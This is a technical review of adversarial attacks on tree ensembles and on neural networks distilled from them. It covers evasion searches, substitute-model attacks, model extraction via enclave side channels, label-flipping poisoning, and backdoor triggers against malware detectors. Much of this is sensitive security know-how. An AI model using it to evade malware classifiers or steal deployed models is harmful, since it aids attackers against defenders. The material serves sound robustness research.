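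An attacker with many inputs to attack doesn't have to start from scratch on each one. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, found that adversarial examples for an ensemble tend to change the same fairly small set of features. Their method quickly identifies that set and uses it to speed up the search on later inputs.

### Nearest neighbours and support vector machines

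A nearest-neighbour classifier also has a flat output, since small changes to an input usually leave the same training examples closest. With $k=1$, the boundary between two training examples of different classes lies halfway between them. Suppose an input is at a distance of 1 from an example of its own class and 3 from an example of the other class on the opposite side. The examples are 4 apart, so the boundary is 2 from each of them and only 1 from the input. To attack such a classifier with gradients, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, replaced the single nearest example with a weighted average over all of them:

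$$p_c(x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} e^{-\lVert x-z_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-z_i\rVert^2}}$$

Here $z_i$ is a training example and $y_i$ is its class. The average depends mostly on the closest examples, but it changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient. The formula gives an attacker a differentiable copy of the classifier without any training, but the attacker needs the stored examples to use it.

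Linear support vector machines are even easier to attack, because the shortest path across a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. Papernot and colleagues moved each input in that direction, which they could read from the model's weights.

### Attack by imitation

An attacker who can only send inputs to a target model and read its answers can train a neural network, called a substitute, on the labels the target returns. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to make adversarial examples and tries them on the target. Training the substitute is ordinary distillation with the target as teacher, but without the consent of the target's owner.

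Papernot and colleagues tested how well substitutes can copy different models on MNIST. Each target had trained on 50,000 digits, while the attacker started with 100 other images and received only hard labels. After training a first substitute, they moved each image in a direction to which the substitute's output was sensitive, had the target label the new images, and trained again. This concentrates the transfer set near the substitute's current decision boundary. They repeated this for about ten rounds. Over ten rounds, the basic version would need 102,400 labels, while one that adds only a random selection of new images from the fourth round onwards would need 3,600.

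The table shows how often the substitutes agreed with their targets on test images, over three variants of the method:

| Target | Neural substitute | Logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78–89% | 65–69% |
| Logistic regression | 82–89% | 72–84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 77–84% | 72–82% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82–86% | 71% |
| Single decision tree | 49–63% | 34–42% |

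The decision tree may have been hard to copy because a single tree can classify an image by a handful of pixels. Small changes to an image can then flip its label in ways that have little to do with the image's overall shape, and a network that starts with 100 images has few examples from which to learn where this happens. Papernot and colleagues suggest instead that the tree was hard to copy because it isn't differentiable. This seems less likely, because the nearest-neighbour classifier isn't differentiable either, and neural substitutes copied it about as well as they copied another network. If the reliance on a few pixels is the reason, a forest should be easier to copy than a single tree because averaging across trees smooths out these flips, but the experiment didn't include a forest.

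These figures also don't show how well a student would do if the teacher's owner cooperated in training it. Bodensteiner's students, which learned from soft labels on 100,000 synthetic inputs, closely matched their forests and boosted trees on most tasks. A company that publishes such a student gives attackers a better substitute than they could train from a few thousand hard labels, and they don't have to query the company's forest to get it.

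As with any student, much of a substitute's agreement with its target can come simply from both being accurate. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, targeted a boosted-tree malware detector using only its hard labels. Their substitute didn't even use the same features as the detector, because it worked on images generated from the bytes of each file. The detector was 97.8% accurate and the substitute 91% accurate, and they agreed on 90% of test files. But two unrelated two-class models with those accuracies, making their errors independently, would agree on

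$$0.978\times0.91+0.022\times0.09\approx 0.892$$

or about 89% of files. If both accuracies hold on the files used for the comparison, the 90% isn't evidence that the substitute had learned the detector's particular mistakes, though the substitute could still be useful to an attacker.

An attack can work even when the substitute is only a rough copy of the target. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on the machine-learning services that Amazon and Google offered at the time, then attacked them using logistic-regression substitutes built with 800 queries each. The Amazon classifier got 96% of the adversarial images wrong and the Google classifier 89%. Amazon's model was also logistic regression, which made it especially easy to attack, and Google didn't disclose what it used. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3, more than 20 times the exact minimum needed to fool boosted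 trees on MNIST. Larger changes can succeed even when the substitute's decision boundary is less accurate.

### Can imitation guarantee a successful attack?

*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that repeatedly distills the teacher to find an adversarial example for a single input. The attack trains a student, makes an adversarial example for the student within a fixed distance of the input, and checks whether the example also fools the teacher. If it doesn't, the attack adds the example to the transfer set with the teacher's soft label and trains the student again. The paper proves that, for neural teachers with soft labels and under certain assumptions, this process eventually finds an example that fools the teacher.

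The proof works because an endless sequence of failed examples in a bounded space must include two, not necessarily consecutive, that are very close together. By the time the attack produces the later one, the student has already learned to match the teacher at the earlier one. If the difference between their outputs can't change much over a short distance, the student also nearly matches the teacher at the later one, so an example that fools the student there also fools the teacher. The proof assumes that every new student fits its whole transfer set closely and that the attack on the student always succeeds.

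The attack needed an average of 33 queries to find its first adversarial example on the image dataset CIFAR-10 when the teacher was a convolutional network and the student was a much smaller one. With a larger student, it needed an average of 530. Both averages include only successful attacks.

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to trees. At a wall, the forest's output jumps while the student's changes continuously, so the difference between them can change arbitrarily fast. The argument still works if the failed examples converge to a point inside a box, where the forest's output is constant, provided the students don't become ever steeper. It fails if the examples converge to a point on a wall. This gap is serious because the forest's decision boundary consists of walls, and attacks on a student that imitates this boundary well will lead there. Hard labels cause a similar problem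 even with neural teachers, and Lukyanov and colleagues say their theorem would need significant changes to cover hard labels.

### Stealing the tree itself

A decision tree has a finite number of features, thresholds and leaf values, so an attacker may be able to recover it exactly instead of imitating it. Suppose a tree sends applicants with an income of 20,000 one way and those with 60,000 the other. By repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range, an attacker can use 16 queries to find the threshold to within 1. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used the probabilities returned by prediction services to tell leaves apart and trace the paths between them.

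When the service returns only a class, such methods can't detect a split that leads to two leaves of the same class, because crossing its threshold doesn't change the answer. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by observing which branches the tree takes. It attacks trees that run inside trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that keep a program's memory secret even from the operating system but still leak traces of which way each comparison went. By combining those traces with ordinary queries, the attack can recover every feature and threshold in the right order, including features that a path tests more than once.

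Sander and colleagues found the weakness in three widely used software libraries and demonstrated the attack on Intel and AMD hardware. The attacker must control the operating system or the software that runs the virtual machine, as a dishonest cloud provider would. This is much more access than a customer has, but trusted execution environments are designed to stop attackers who have it.

Extracting a forest from its answers should be harder than extracting one tree, because a single split barely changes a large forest's average. An attacker might see the change in an unrounded probability, but would see it in a hard label only very close to the decision boundary. An attacker who has the exact trees, however, doesn't need a substitute model. The leaf search and the integer program work directly on the copy, and every adversarial example they find also fools the original.

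### Forests as a shield for networks

If forests have no gradient to follow, putting one on top of a neural network might protect the network. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on three image classifiers, replacing the last layers of each with a forest trained on the output of the remaining layers. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points. A strong gradient attack that always succeeded against the original networks never succeeded against the combined models, because it couldn't compute a gradient through the forest. An attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input succeeded in at most 5.4% of attempts, down from between 87% and 99%.

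The forest gave little protection against the substitute attack. Ding and colleagues trained substitute networks on the labels of both the original and the combined models, then used these substitutes to make adversarial examples. Across five tests, the success rates with and without the forest differed by no more than 2.6 points. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, for instance, the attack fooled one of the CIFAR-10 networks 70.3% of the time without a forest and 69.7% with one. The substitutes on CIFAR-10 were only 40% to 46% accurate, so they must have been poor copies. However, Ding and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size, and some of the errors may have been unrelated to the substitutes' gradients.

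They also tried examples made for the original network on the combined model, and fewer than 10% succeeded. But they had set that attack to stop as soon as an example crossed the original network's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary in the combined model could be enough to make the example fail. The success rate was higher when the forest replaced only the last few layers, at 37% for one network and 57% for another.

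Cohen and Giryes (2021), in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, tested a similar defence against an attacker who distils the forest. Their system makes 256 randomly altered versions of each image, runs them through a network and gives the resulting logits to a forest of 1,000 trees. Against a standard gradient attack that did not account for the alterations or the forest, the system kept 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the unprotected network's accuracy fell to zero. For the stronger test, they trained a six-layer network to imitate the forest and attached it to the original network. The combined network was differentiable end to end, so the attack could follow its gradient and account for the random alterations.

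Accuracy fell to 8.8%, compared with 8.4% for the network alone on the altered images. On three other image datasets, the forest added between 0.8 and 3.6 points. The defence held up well only when the underlying network had already been trained on adversarial examples. It then kept 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 84.0% that the adversarially trained network kept without the defence.

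In this attack, a forest's student directly helped to defeat the forest. The result doesn't show how closely the student had to match the forest, because the forest classified a network's logits and the attack could have worked mostly by changing those logits. A forest that takes tabular data directly as input has no vulnerable network beneath it, so an attacker would have to use the student to find the forest's own weak points.

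## When an attack on the teacher also fools the student

An attacker who cannot inspect a student network may still have the forest it was distilled from. The company might have published the forest before switching to the network, or the attacker might have stolen it. The attacker can then use the leaf search or the integer program to make adversarial examples for the forest, and try them on the student. Whether the examples fool the student depends on how closely it follows the forest at the altered inputs, and agreement on ordinary test examples doesn't measure that.

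### How close the student has to be

Lukyanov and colleagues call an adversarial example transferable if both models give the same class to the clean input and the same wrong class to the altered one. With two classes, a simple condition guarantees this. Let $t$ and $s$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the positive class, $x$ the clean input and $x'$ the altered one. An attack that fools the teacher also fools the student if, for some number $e$,

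$$|s(x)-t(x)|\le e,\qquad |s(x')-t(x')|\le e,\qquad |t(x)-\tfrac12|>e,\qquad |t(x')-\tfrac12|>e$$

The teacher's probability is more than $e$ away from one half at both inputs, so a student whose error is at most $e$ predicts the same class as the teacher at each. An attack that changes the teacher's class therefore changes the student's too. With more than two classes, the teacher's highest class probability has to exceed its second highest by more than $2e$, because the student's errors can lower the first by $e$ and raise the second by $e$. The argument uses only the models' outputs, so it applies to any kind of teacher.

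The five-tree forest has its boundary at 0.50, and its logistic student has one at about 0.51. Moving an input from 0.55 to 0.499 lowers the forest's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 and the student's from 0.58 to 0.48. The condition holds because the student is within 0.08 of the forest at both points, while the forest is 0.1 from one half, so the attack transfers. Moving an input from 0.45 to 0.501 raises the forest's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, but the student still gives 0.48. Its error of 0.12 exceeds the forest's margin of 0.1, and the attack doesn't fool the student. Moving the input further, to 0.52, would fool both models.

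The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a student whose error exceeds the teacher's margin can still fall on the same side of one half as the teacher by chance. It is hardest to meet for attacks that find the smallest change to the input that fools the teacher. In a forest of 500 fully grown trees, the nearest adversarial example may leave only 251 trees voting for the wrong class. The forest's margin is then 0.002, so a student with an error of 0.01 could choose either class.

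An attacker who wants to fool the student should therefore move the input past the nearest point where the forest's prediction changes. The search that Zhang and colleagues devised only requires the chosen leaves' values to sum to less than zero. With 500 trees, requiring a sum below $-50$ would push the forest's score for the correct class below 0.4. This would also fool any student whose score is within 0.1 of the forest's at both the clean and the altered input, provided that the forest was confident enough about the clean input for the student to classify it correctly. The stricter requirement calls for a larger change to the input.

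Average fidelity gives only a rough idea of $e$. On 14 of Bodensteiner's 19 tasks, teacher and student differed by less than 0.05 on average. By Markov's inequality, they differ by 0.2 or more on at most a quarter of the test examples for such a task. But that limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test set. An attacker chooses the altered inputs, so the difference on them can be much larger.

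### A pocket the student never sees

Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 1 and every true label is positive. The teacher gives the positive class 0.9 everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.52, where it gives 0.1. An attacker can fool this teacher by moving an input from 0.49 to 0.50. Whether the same move fools the student depends first on whether the transfer set has any inputs in the pocket. If it consists of $n$ uniform random points, they all miss with probability

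$$(1-0.02)^n$$

which is 0.13 for 100 points and about two in a billion for 1,000. With more features, a pocket that is narrow in each of them is much easier to miss, for the same reason as the ten-feature box.

Even with 1,000 points, about 20 of them in the pocket, the student may not learn the pocket. To match the teacher at both the pocket's edge and its centre, the student's probability must fall from 0.9 to 0.1 over a distance of 0.01, which requires an average slope of at least 80. For the student to be fooled at the centre, its probability only has to fall to 0.5, but that still requires a slope of 40.

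The loss gives the student little reason to become so steep. If it predicts 0.9 everywhere, its Kullback–Leibler penalty is about 1.76 inside the pocket and zero outside, an average of only 0.035. A student that can't represent fine detail will compromise. For instance, if its output at each point is the teacher's average over a surrounding window of width $w$, its output at the centre of the pocket is

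$$0.9-0.8\times\frac{0.02}{w}$$

for any $w$ of at least 0.02. This drops below one half only when $w$ is less than 0.04, so a student that averages over more than twice the width of the pocket never changes class. It agrees with the teacher on 98% of uniform test inputs, yet no attack that moves an input into the pocket fools it.

Exact attacks on trees search for the nearest box of the wrong class, however small. They therefore tend to find pockets like this one, which are the parts of the forest a student is least likely to copy. A fully grown forest can form such a pocket around a mislabelled example it has memorised.

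The choice of transfer set can then affect whether the student learns the pocket, which uniform sampling hides. If the forest labels its own training inputs, the transfer set includes the mislabelled example, so the student gets a label from the middle of the pocket. Out-of-bag labels usually avoid this. Fresh real inputs may miss the pocket altogether. Two students of the same forest could therefore have almost the same accuracy even though only one shares this weakness.

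### Copied errors, lost pockets and new weaknesses

Distillation should copy the teacher's errors well when they span a region that contains many transfer inputs, because the student repeatedly receives the wrong label there and a smooth function can fit it. Errors confined to small regions are more likely to disappear, for the reasons above. The student can also have weaknesses that the teacher lacks, either because it is a network or because it is too small.

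Experiments with neural teachers support the idea that students copy a teacher's broad errors. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher to classify gender from photographs of faces, using a racial mix that made it perform relatively poorly on one group. They trained students on a different mix, chosen so that a network trained without a teacher performed about equally well on every group. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but raised it less for the group on which the teacher did badly, so the student became less fair.

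In a much larger study, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sound and text. They compared each student with an independently trained network and with one whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. Distillation increased students' agreement with their teachers inconsistently, and often only slightly. Where the increase was substantial, it was usually greater on inputs the teacher had got wrong than on those it had got right.

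A ceiling may explain part of that imbalance. Accurate networks already agree on most inputs that one of them classifies correctly, so distillation has little room to raise agreement there. If agreement starts at 97% on the teacher's correct answers and 40% on its mistakes, it can rise by at most 3 points on the former and 60 on the latter. Even so, distillation does make the student share more of the teacher's mistakes, and an attacker who knows the teacher's mistakes can use the shared ones against the student without altering any input.

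There is no comparable measurement for narrow pockets. Where a student beat its forest, Reinders and Rosenhahn's explanation is that a small student cannot overfit as the trees did. This is consistent with smoothing, but they did not test whether particular pockets had disappeared.

Weaknesses that only the student has are easier to find. The five-tree forest's student has a tiny one between 0.50 and 0.51. Moving an input from 0.55 to 0.505 changes the student's class but not the forest's. Measurements on tabular data suggest that networks can have much larger ones. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacked a random forest and a regularisation learning network, which is designed for tables, on the same three datasets. On a loan dataset, the forest's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 27.5% and the network's from 68.1% to zero. On a dataset of web addresses, the forest's fell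 from 95.9% to 48.3% and the network's from 94.4% to 10.6%.

A network distilled from either forest could therefore be easier to attack than its teacher, even if it copied none of the teacher's weak points. However, these networks were not students, and the comparison may make the forests look more robust than they are, because an attack that benefits from gradients cannot use them on a forest. On the third dataset, the forest was easier to attack, falling from 49.3% to 11.0% while the network fell only from 77.5% to 60.9%. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) reports that students of ordinary neural teachers are not robust either, but that students of robust teachers are more robust.

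### Transfer without distillation

Two models trained on the same task often share adversarial examples even if neither has learned from the other. Researchers have to subtract this baseline before claiming that a student inherited a weakness. Papernot and colleagues measured it on MNIST in 2016, before they trained their substitutes. They made adversarial images for each of the five models that later served as targets, then tried them on the other four and on a majority vote of all five.

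The images transferred unevenly between models. Those made for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates between 47% and 89% depending on which model the images were made for. The neural network was the hardest, with rates between 0.8% and 38%. The majority vote gave limited protection, and images made for logistic regression still fooled it 44% of the time.

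For distillation from trees, the relevant case is an attack on the decision tree that also fools the neural network. The tree attacks fooled the network at most 38% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the others because the tree attacks changed the images far less, and a smaller change is less likely to cross another model's boundary, whatever kind of model it was made for. The average change, measured by summing the absolute changes to all the pixels, was 1.05% for the tree attacks and 11.5% for the rest. Papernot and colleagues had no way to make the tree attack larger.

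They also tested transfer between models of the same kind, training five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Images made to fool one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and images made to fool one neural network fooled the others at least 49% of the time. None of these networks had been distilled from another, so attacks on a neural teacher could fool its student about half the time even if distillation passed on no weaknesses.

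Trees, nearest neighbours and support vector machines shared fewer adversarial images with other models of their own kind. For trees and nearest neighbours, Papernot and colleagues again point to the lack of a gradient. But an attack on a tree can also exploit one threshold on one pixel, which a tree trained on different images of digits may not use. If so, much of what the attack exploits is specific to that tree, and a student is unlikely to share it unless distillation passes it on.

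### What neural students inherit

Ojha and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's vulnerability a student inherits by comparing a distilled student with one trained without a teacher. They took 5,000 test photographs from ImageNet and altered each with five small gradient steps designed to fool the teacher. About 85% of the altered images succeeded, and the team tried only those on both students.

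When the teacher was ResNet-50 and the student ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family, the images fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52%, depending on the method of distillation. Distillation added about 4 to 8 percentage points, so the independent student's rate was at least 85% of the distilled students' rates. The images still fooled the distilled students more often when the researchers chose settings that made those students no more accurate than the independent one.

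Another experiment tested whether distillation makes networks fragile in general. Images made to attack a network unrelated to the teacher fooled the distilled and independent students in another pair about equally often, so the distilled student's extra vulnerability seems specific to attacks on the teacher.

On CIFAR-100, the effect was larger for some pairs of networks. The table shows the share of images made to fool the teacher that also fooled the student. These distilled students learned from the teacher's outputs and the true labels, without matching its internal layers. A forest's student could also learn only from outputs and labels, since a forest has no such layers.

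| Teacher | Student | Independent student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-40-2 | ShuffleNetV1 | 31.2% | 48.6% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-8 | 42.4% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | 43.3% |

The effect disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the student was a ResNet-18. The attacks then fooled the distilled and independent students at similar rates. Other properties also transferred poorly from transformers to convolutional networks. Ojha and colleagues think the two architectures learn the task too differently for current distillation methods to overcome.

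This transfer is surprising because the student learns from the teacher's outputs on normal images and never sees its outputs on altered ones. Ojha and colleagues explain it geometrically. If the teacher is linear and computes the score $w\cdot x+b$ from $m$ features, it has $m+1$ parameters, and its scores on $m+1$ suitably varied inputs determine them all. A linear student that matches those scores has exactly the teacher's boundary, so every attack on one works on the other. The true labels show only which side of the boundary each input lies on, and many different boundaries fit the same labels.

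For deeper networks, the match is only partial. The researchers trained a teacher on ordinary, coloured and textured-background digits, but distilled it using only the ordinary ones. They compared how the models divided flat slices of the input space, using a score that is 1 when two models divide a slice identically. On coloured digits, an independent student scored 0.42 for similarity to the teacher, while a student distilled on the teacher's outputs scored 0.67. On ordinary digits, distillation raised the score only from 0.91 to 0.93.

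### Soft labels and the teacher's identity

If soft labels pass on a teacher's particular decision boundary, two equally accurate teachers should produce recognisably different students. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, tested this on a year of encrypted internet traffic. The models had to identify which of 102 web services each connection belonged to. One teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the other was a single wider network, and both taught students with the same small architecture.

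The test did not involve attacks. For every connection, Abbasi computed each model's energy score, a single number calculated from all the logits that indicates how familiar the connection looks to the model. The correlation between a student's scores and each teacher's then showed which teacher it resembled more. Even a student trained without a teacher resembled the ensemble more, so Abbasi subtracted that student's preference from the distilled students' preferences. What is left is the shift towards the student's own teacher:

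| Student's own teacher | Labels | Other teacher | Shift towards own teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Soft, $T=4$ | Wide network | +0.007 |
| Wide network | Soft, $T=4$ | Ensemble | +0.026 |
| Ensemble | Soft, $T=1$ | Wide network | +0.001 |
| Wide network | Soft, $T=1$ | Ensemble | 0.000 |
| Ensemble | Hard | Wide network | 0.000 |
| One ensemble member | Soft, $T=4$ | Another member | +0.022 |
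| Transformer | Soft, $T=4$ | Ensemble | +0.043 |

Only the shifts at $T=4$ were distinguishable from zero. Abbasi preregistered the first two tests, while the last three rows come from exploratory analyses added later. The two ensemble members differed only in their random seed, so the student learned something specific to one trained model. The shifts are small, though. The preference of a student trained without a teacher typically varied by 0.006 among equally good ensemble members, about as much as the smallest distinguishable shift in the table.

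Temperature had this effect because the teachers were about 96% accurate and very confident, so at $T=1$ their soft labels were almost hard labels and contained little else to copy. Raising the temperature to 4 made the small probabilities matter but lowered macro-F1 by about 1.6 points. Anyone who chooses the temperature for accuracy alone might therefore reduce what the student inherits without knowing it.

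Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite, that higher temperatures made students resemble their teachers less. A difference in the loss may explain this. Abbasi's loss includes the factor $T^2$, but the loss in Mason-Williams and colleagues' paper, as written, omits it, so a higher temperature also weakens the teacher's influence on training. Behrens and Zdeborová's results with memorising teachers also suggest that students copy more at higher temperatures.

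The zero for hard labels means that copying the ensemble's decisions did not make a student's energy scores more like the ensemble's. But an attack depends on where the class changes, and hard labels do give information about that. In the five-tree example, hard labels placed the student's boundary more accurately than soft labels did. A student trained on hard labels could therefore share many adversarial examples with its teacher even though its confidence follows a different pattern.

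Some weaknesses that a student seems to inherit from its teacher may come from training on soft labels instead. When trained without a teacher, Abbasi's student detected unknown services that resembled known ones with an AUC of 0.846. Distillation from the ensemble at $T=4$ lowered this to 0.788, below the ensemble's own 0.805. Label smoothing, which uses no teacher and mixes the true labels with a small uniform probability for every class, lowered it almost as much, to 0.795.

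Abbasi's experiments also show a weakness in the student itself. They added an artificial feature to the training data that matched the class with a chosen reliability and was otherwise random, and measured how much macro-F1 a model lost when the feature pointed to the wrong class instead of the right one. At a reliability of 0.9, a teacher network lost 0.103, a student trained directly lost 0.185 and a distilled student lost 0.196. At 0.5, the losses were 0.037, 0.069 and 0.068. The small networks relied on the shortcut nearly twice as much as the teacher, whether or not they were distilled from the teacher. An attacker who could control that feature would therefore do more damage to the student than to the teacher.

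### From neural teachers to trees

These results apply most directly to support vector machines. A linear support vector machine's score is proportional to the distance from its boundary, so the geometric argument by Ojha and colleagues fits it almost exactly. With Platt scaling, however, the student learns a boundary where $a\,s(x)+b=0$, while the machine may still change class where $s(x)=0$. Unless $b$ is zero, the two boundaries are parallel but separate, and an attack that only just crosses the machine's boundary may not reach the student's.

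A single tree gives every input in a leaf's box the same soft label, so the label doesn't indicate how far an input is from the box's edge. Averaging many trees restores some of this information, because more trees usually vote for a class when the input is deeper inside that class's region. In the five-tree forest, the vote share rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8 as the input moves away from the boundary on the positive side. The forest's soft labels therefore describe the area around the boundary only down to about the scale of the gaps between splits. The student could inherit broad weaknesses this way, but mostly not weaknesses confined to pockets narrower than those gaps.

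Temperature also affects boosted ensembles and forests differently. A confident boosted teacher resembles Abbasi's teachers, so $T=4$ should reveal distinctions that $T=1$ hides. When all the trees in a forest agree, raising the temperature reveals no such distinctions, and two different forests that agree on the same class would give the student the same clipped label. The student can therefore learn what is particular to its forest only from inputs on which the trees disagree.

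Attacks on tree ensembles also differ from those in the experiments by Ojha and colleagues, which move many pixels at once along the teacher's gradient. Networks trained on similar data often respond to changes in similar directions. An attack on a tree ensemble moves a few features just past the exact thresholds in its trees, and there is no reason to expect the student to be sensitive at the same values unless its boundary lies very close to the forest's.

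All of this suggests that minimal attacks on forests will transfer to students less often than the neural results imply. The failure with the transformer teacher supports this, since a forest differs from a student network far more than a transformer does. However, Abbasi measured the largest shift with a transformer teacher, although a large difference between two teachers also makes it easier to tell which one a student follows. Many tabular problems are also much smaller than ImageNet. With eight features and 100,000 labelled inputs, a student can follow a forest far more closely than ResNet-18 follows a vision transformer, and larger attacks could then transfer often.

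### Testing a forest and its student

No published experiment appears to have measured how often adversarial examples made for a tree teacher fool its distilled network, compared with the same network trained without the teacher. The closest work is by Papernot and colleagues, who trained substitute models on a decision tree's hard labels. But those substitutes copied the tree poorly, and they were built for the opposite attack, in which examples made on the student are used against the teacher. Cohen and Giryes also attacked in that direction, using a forest's student to defeat the forest.

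The missing experiment would not be expensive. It could proceed as follows:

1. Divide a labelled dataset into one part for training the forest, one for the transfer set and one for testing. With a fresh transfer set, the forest's labels are not memorised, and with real inputs, the true labels are available for comparison.
2. Train the same network three times, with the same starting weights and inputs, on the true labels, the forest's hard labels and its soft labels. A fourth network, trained with label smoothing, would reveal any effect of softness alone.
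3. Choose test inputs that the forest and all the networks classify correctly, and attack the forest on each. Make one version that barely changes the forest's class and others that push its probability for the wrong class to 0.6 and 0.7.
4. Try every altered input on every network, together with random changes of the same size.
5. Repeat the attacks on a second forest, equally accurate but trained on different data.

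If attacks on the forest fool the soft-label student more often than the network trained on true labels, that is evidence that the student inherited weaknesses from the forest. Comparing the soft-label student with the hard-label student separates the effect of the forest's probabilities from that of its decisions. The second forest serves as a control, like the unrelated network in the experiment by Ojha and colleagues. If attacks on the second forest fool the soft-label student just as often as attacks on the first, the student may have become more fragile in general, or may have learned something that all forests trained on that data share.

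The effect may be small, so the test needs many inputs. With 5,000 inputs and fooling rates near 50%, the difference between two networks has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, small enough to detect the 4 to 8 point effect found on ImageNet. With 500 inputs, the standard error is about 3 points, which could hide such an effect. Each network would also need several training runs with different random seeds, since two runs on identical labels can produce different decision boundaries.

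The same data could show whether narrow pockets of error disappear in the student. For each successful attack on the forest, the researchers could sample points close to the altered input and record how many the forest also gets wrong. The larger the share, the broader the region of error the attack reached. If smoothing works as the one-feature example predicts, attacks that end in broad regions should fool the student much more often than those that end in narrow pockets. Attacking the student directly and trying the results on the forest would find weaknesses that only the student has.

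## When the teacher has been poisoned

An attacker who can alter a forest's training data can create new weak points for the student to copy, rather than searching for existing ones. If poisoning shifts the forest's decision boundary across a wide region, the student receives wrong labels on ordinary inputs. A backdoor, however, changes the forest's prediction only when the trigger is present, so the student can learn it only if the transfer set contains the trigger or something close to it.

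### From flipped labels to wrong soft labels

The simplest poisoning attack flips labels and leaves the features alone. Flipped labels affect a tree first through its choice of splits. A common training rule measures how mixed a group of examples is by its entropy, which for a share $p$ of positive examples is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 for an even mixture of two classes and 0 for a single class. A split's information gain is the entropy before the split minus the size-weighted average entropy of the two sides. The tree uses the split with the highest gain.

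*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives an example of a split with four positive examples and one negative on its left, and two positive and four negative on its right. Flipping one of the positive labels on the left cuts the split's gain from 0.16 to 0.05, which could lead the training algorithm to choose a different split. Flipping the negative label on the left instead raises the gain to 0.44. Near the root of a real tree, one label among thousands rarely changes which split is chosen, so a single flip usually alters only a small subtree further down.

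Flips also change the class frequencies in the leaves, even where every split survives. Suppose a leaf's true share of positives is $p$ and the attacker flips a random share $\rho$ of all labels. The leaf's expected frequency becomes

$$p'=(1-\rho)\,p+\rho\,(1-p)=p+\rho\,(1-2p)$$

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a class probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Random flips therefore pull the teacher's soft labels toward 0.5 without moving the decision boundary on average. At 35%, 0.9 falls to 0.62, and chance variation in a small leaf can easily push that below 0.5.

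Flipping only positive labels does move the boundary. The frequency of positive labels becomes $(1-\rho)\,p$, and with $\rho=0.3$ it drops below one half wherever $p$ was below 0.71. An attacker who does this in a region holding a tenth of the data has to flip at most 3% of all labels. A student trained on the resulting soft labels learns the shifted boundary from ordinary inputs, without a trigger.

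In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) found that randomly flipping labels made random forests less accurate, while corrupting feature values had little effect. On datasets of musk molecules, Android malware and spam, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points, and flipping 35% lowered it by 17 to 23 points.

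Calzavara and colleagues chose which labels to flip by estimating how much each flip would damage the model. With 10% of labels flipped, the forest's F1 score (which balances missed positives against false alarms) fell from 0.92 to 0.70 on spam and from 0.88 to as low as 0.34 on musk molecules. They left random flips out of their results because they were so much less effective. The attack assumes complete knowledge of the training data and settings. Their forests also had at most 15 trees, each trained on every example, so larger forests whose trees are trained on random samples may be less vulnerable.

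Neither team distilled its forests. A student should copy the forest's errors well if they cover broad regions, as neural students did with their teachers' errors in experiments by Ojha and colleagues. Isolated flipped labels are more likely to disappear, because the student smooths over them or the engineer uses out-of-bag labels. Clustered flips survive out-of-bag labelling because trees that didn't train on a given flipped example still trained on its flipped neighbours.

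### Backdoors in tree models

Damage on this scale would show up on a clean test set, but a backdoor might not. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) poisoned the training data of several malware detectors with correctly labelled harmless files that carried a trigger. They then measured how often each detector still caught malware with the same trigger, counting only malware the clean model had recognised.

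Their main dataset had 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, each described by 2,351 features. They trained a LightGBM boosted-tree model and a four-layer neural network on it. They also attacked a random forest that classified PDF files and a linear support vector machine that classified Android apps.

| Detector | Training data poisoned | Features in the trigger | Triggered malware still caught |
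|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.25% | 8 | 31% |
| LightGBM | 1% | 8 | 3% |
| LightGBM | 1% | 16 | 0.02% |
| Neural network | 1% | 16 | 37% |
| Neural network | 1% | 128 | 2% |
| Random forest (PDFs) | 1.5% | 30 | 21% |
| Support vector machine (Android) | 2% | 30 | 43% |

LightGBM's accuracy on clean files stayed near 98.6% throughout. With the same amount of poison and the same trigger size, the trees were much easier to backdoor than the network.

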